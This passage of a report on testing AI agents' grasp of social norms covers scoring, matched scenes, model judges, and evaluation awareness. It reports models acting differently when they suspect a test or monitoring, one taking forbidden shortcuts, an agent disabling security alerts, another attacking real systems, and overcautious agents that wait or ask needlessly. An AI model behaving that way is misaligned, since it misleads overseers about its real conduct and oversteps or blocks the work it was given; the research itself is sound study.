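Another option is to score an act by the share of raters who would accept it. In the example, "a medical appointment" would earn 0.7, and "she's out until noon" might earn 1. Majority scoring treats the two answers as equally good, while proportional scoring rewards the agent for choosing the one that nobody minds. Proportional scoring still measures only what people accept, so if nine raters in ten expect a woman to take the minutes, an agent that picks a woman earns 0.9.

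A test can also count a range of answers as correct. In the study of when an AI should join a group chat, people agreed on an acceptable moment far more often than on the best one. A test that counts only the best moment as correct would often penalise an agent for choosing an acceptable one.

### Caution mistaken for sensitivity

Suppose a robot has to collect parcels from a counter. In 100 scenes people are queueing, so it should wait. In another 100, people are standing around the counter chatting, and it should go ahead. The table compares two invented agents with one that always waits.

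| | Agent A | Agent B | Always waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits when there is a queue | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Waits when there is no queue | 85% | 10% | 100% |
| Difference | 5 points | 60 points | 0 points |
| Right over all 200 scenes | 52.5% | 80% | 50% |

A test with only the queue scenes would rank B last, even though B is the only one of the three whose behaviour depends much on whether there is a queue.

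Psychologists separate how well somebody can tell two situations apart from how ready they are to react. A common measure of the first is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of queue scenes in which the agent waits, F is the share of scenes without a queue in which it waits, and z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. A's d′ is about 0.25 and B's is about 1.81. If a designer made A bolder, so that it waited in 10 per cent of the scenes without a queue, and its d′ stayed the same, it would wait in 15 per cent of the queue scenes, compared with 70 per cent for B.

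A could still be the better choice for some jobs. It jumps 10 queues and waits needlessly 85 times, whereas B jumps 30 and waits needlessly 10 times. A does less harm overall if jumping a queue is more than 3.75 times as bad as a needless wait. A's caution would then be useful, but it wouldn't show that A can recognise a queue.

Matched pairs make the difference easier to measure. The two scenes in a pair show the same counter and the same five people, and differ only in how the people are standing. An agent passes a pair if it gets both scenes right, so the agent that always waits passes none. If an agent's errors in the two scenes are independent, A passes 13.5 per cent of pairs (0.90 × 0.15) and B passes 63 per cent (0.70 × 0.90).

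A pair of scenes can still mislead if the agent reacts to something that accompanies the norm rather than to the norm itself. If every queue scene has a rope barrier, an agent can pass by stopping at ropes. Designers can vary what marks the queue from pair to pair. They can also add pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a shirt. The agent should act the same way in both scenes of these pairs.

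The main tests of norms in this discussion don't pair scenes where a norm requires a change in behavior with similar scenes where it doesn't. In NormAct, Zhao and colleagues designed every scene so that the agent must change what it does to follow the norm. Their matched conditions vary the guidance but keep the scene the same. In NormGym, Li and colleagues built every test episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Both tests also require the agent to reach its goal, so it can't pass just by waiting. But an agent that takes pointless detours, or asks permission to pick up its own bag, could still do well.

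EgoNormia includes wrong answers that would be right in slightly different scenes, but the test shows the model only the original video. Filming or generating those other scenes would create pairs of similar scenes with different right answers.

Tests of when to help or speak do more to penalise overeager agents. ContextAgent's benchmark includes moments when the user wants no help, and the turn-taking test gives speaking and silence equal weight. ProMemAgent's test comes closest to using matched pairs, because each story has four versions and only one calls for a reminder. A similar set of stories about norms would show whether an agent knows when a norm no longer applies.

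### Models as judges

Checking thousands of responses by hand is expensive, so researchers often have a language model do it. GPT-4o-mini judged what the agent said in four of NormAct's eleven tasks. A person using the same criteria agreed with the automatic scorer on 238 of 240 sampled outputs.

A raw percentage like this can exaggerate how good a judge is. If two judges each passed 95 per cent of outputs at random, they would agree about 90 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

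α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey described below, reports this score for the sorting of written answers into categories. On 30 answers to each of two questions, two human coders scored 0.87 and 0.89. When the researchers added Claude Opus 4.7 as a third coder, the scores were 0.82 and 0.84. The model then sorted the remaining answers.

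The model did nearly as well as a person here, but people had already written the categories and rules. Human raters disagreed with NormGym's model judge far more often than with NormAct's, probably because grading a description of a hidden norm takes more interpretation. Judging whether a remark to Ben was tactful would take even more. High agreement on one kind of judgement is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on another.

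Style can also sway model judges. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether conversations came from tests or real use. In one experiment, six models judged real-use conversations that the same six had generated. All the judges, whichever company made them, rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. The choice of generating model accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, though ideally it would have made no difference.

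Models hardly favoured their own family in that experiment. But a bias that all the judges share, like the models' common errors about everyday norms, is harder to catch, because a second judge from another company will have it too. Researchers who use several model judges still need people to check a sample of the judgments, preferably people from the community whose norms are in question.

### Simulated people

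The people an agent meets in a test are often programs too. Real customers in NormGym's café would overlook some violations, frown at others, and occasionally frown at someone who had done nothing wrong. A model would probably learn less from their reactions than from the scripted customers' red crosses.

A simulated user can also be too agreeable, like the one in PrivacyBench, which makes asking the user look more useful than it may be with a busy person. Another could be too uncooperative, for example by never volunteering information that a helpful colleague would add.

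To find out how much this matters, researchers could have people play the insiders in some episodes and compare how often and how soon people and programs object, and whether the agent's score changes. Similar averages wouldn't be enough. If simulated and real colleagues each object to one message in ten, but to different messages, an agent that learns from the simulation will learn the wrong norm.

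### Signs of social skill

Researchers can ask users how socially skilled an agent seems, which avoids both model judges and simulated people, but users can rate only what they notice. In April 2026, Mathur and colleagues gave 200 adults in the United States short definitions of "AI agent" and "social intelligence", then surveyed them. Of the participants, 89 per cent said they had already dealt with an agent that seemed socially intelligent, nearly always a chatbot. Participants described in their own words what made an agent seem socially intelligent, or what would convince them that one was. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how an agent could show some of these signs without reading the situation.

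| Sign | Share who mentioned it | How an agent could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the flow of a conversation | 36.0% | Refer back to the user's last sentence |
| Communicating like a human | 31.5% | Use casual phrases with everyone |
| Understanding the current situation | 30.0% | Hard to imitate for long |
| Recognising emotions | 29.5% | Name the usual emotion for the topic |
| Expressing empathy | 27.0% | Begin every reply with sympathy |
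| Offering help unasked | 25.0% | End every reply with an offer |
| Following social conventions | 14.5% | Say "please" and "thank you" |

Participants also rated current agents on a five-point scale. Those who thought agents recognise emotions and respond well to them also tended to think agents have social intelligence (rank correlation 0.64). The correlation was 0.56 for seeming natural and human-like, and 0.37 for acting with purpose and intentions of their own. All seven correlations were positive, so part of the pattern may be that people who like chatbots rate them highly on everything. The survey can't show that any of these signs causes people to think agents have social intelligence.

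It does suggest what training on ratings would produce. An agent that tells Ana "that sounds stressful" shows a sign of empathy whether or not she is stressed. If the same agent leaves the hospital out of its answer to Ben, he can't give it credit because he doesn't know what it left out. Much tact consists of such omissions. The people who benefit from them may not be users, in which case nobody asks them for a rating.

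Ratings also depend on which question people answer. Mathur and colleagues described 12 uses of agents to participants, such as a robot that notices a confused hospital visitor and gives directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' ratings were on average 0.20 higher for how glad they were that a service existed for others than for how willing they were to seek it out themselves. Some participants may not have needed the service. But a developer who asks only whether such agents should exist will get a more favourable answer than one who asks people whether they would use one.

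User ratings are the right measure of whether people enjoy talking to an agent. Researchers could test tact by showing the people affected what the agent knew, said and left out, and then asking whether they would have wanted something different.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Tests of social adaptation are especially vulnerable to such evaluation awareness because they look for agents that notice small cues about their situation. Suppose a simulated office has eight employees, and the only interesting calendar entry is a hospital visit that a colleague soon asks about. An agent that reads its surroundings well may notice that this is unrealistic and infer that it is being tested.

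EvalDetectBench measures how well models can tell tests from real use when asked directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 413 conversations and task records from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read these and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether it seemed to serve a real need. The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model did best in each of three companies' model families.

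These scores are meant as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The material was mostly short questions, chats and coding sessions, so agents might find a simulated office easier or harder to recognise as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that a simple classifier using a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied.

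Developers have seen models reason about tests more as training proceeds. EvalDetectBench cites figures from Anthropic showing that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 voices it significantly more than earlier models did. OpenAI found that, during some of the training meant to improve their abilities, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen.

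The latest figures in Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on new models, also count awareness of being tested that a model doesn't voice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each record of an automated audit, and a judge model scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness seems connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These percentages can't be compared with those for Sonnet 4.5, which counted only what the model wrote. The post also criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

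### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and work by Nayan and others which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

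Matched pairs can also help, by changing only what the model is told about being watched. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas where they could follow a rule or express a value such as sympathy. Depending on the model, the share of answers that followed the rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between a prompt that said the answer might be monitored and one that said it would not be. The models were mostly small or old. The rules were also worded differently for different values, which may explain some of the differences between values.

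In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative and deliberately used the change of wording that seemed most telling. The method may also understate the effect of awareness, because a model that already suspects a test learns little from being told that it is in one.

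Models that recognise a test don't always behave better in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

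The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have affected their success. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for runs in which it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. The second rate is presumably lower because a model that mistakes a warning for a trick has a reason to ignore it. The models were adapting to what they thought, sometimes wrongly, an examiner wanted. However, the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

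A simple calculation shows when awareness distorts a result. Let r be the share of test scenes in which the agent thinks it is being tested, and d the share of real situations in which it thinks so. Let a be its rate of good behaviour when it thinks so, and u the rate when it doesn't. If the scenes are otherwise alike, then

test score − real performance = (r − d)(a − u)

Suppose the assistant keeps Ana's hospital visit private 95 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 75 per cent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 70 per cent of test scenes and 10 per cent of real meetings, it will keep the visit private 89 per cent of the time in the test and 77 per cent of the time at work. The gap disappears if the assistant is equally suspicious in both places, or if it behaves the same whatever it believes. If suspecting a test makes it behave worse, as may have happened with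 the warnings, the test understates how well it behaves at work.

Developers can try to make r smaller with more realistic scenes, but later models may recognise scenes that fooled earlier ones. They can also try to bring a and u together by training a model to behave consistently, which Anthropic's guidelines for Claude encourage. The value of d matters too, because an agent can mistake real life for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems. Evaluators sometimes can't estimate these quantities well enough to reach a conclusion. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

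### Watching agents at work

Observing agents in real use does not require invented offices or simulated colleagues, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. Infobae reports that a user at OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. The user almost certainly meant only casual messages, but a test designer could easily have failed to anticipate that an agent would read the instruction so literally.

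OpenAI reports, in an account of safeguards for long-running models, that it built tests from failures it had observed, and that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is some evidence that a test that resembles real use closely enough can predict how a model will behave, though OpenAI changed other safeguards in the same period.

OpenAI also uses agents as auditors that search for bad behaviour. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the auditors' findings depend on their access and resources, and do not show how common a problem is in real use. If an auditor got Ana's assistant to reveal her appointment after 500 attempts, that would prove the assistant can reveal it, but would not show how often Ben would succeed.

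Observing an agent at work also has limits. Nobody has labelled the right answer in advance, and satisfied users can easily miss a leak, as the PrivacyBench results suggest. People also stop using an agent where it has embarrassed them. If Ana's team bans the assistant from sensitive meetings, its record will improve even though the assistant hasn't changed. When it behaves well in a real meeting, observers can't tell whether it noticed the client or would have kept quiet anyway, because they can't rerun the meeting without her.

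Serious failures may be too rare to observe in time. If an agent makes a particular mistake with probability p in each meeting, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n meetings is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. To be reasonably confident that the assistant reveals a medical secret in fewer than one meeting in 10,000, testers would have to check about 30,000 meetings and find no disclosure.

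Those checks would require reading what Ben, Ana and their clients said, although they agreed only to an assistant that takes notes. The firm could instead ask everyone once a month whether the assistant had said anything they wished it hadn't. That would be far less intrusive, but Ana could report only the disclosures she had heard about.
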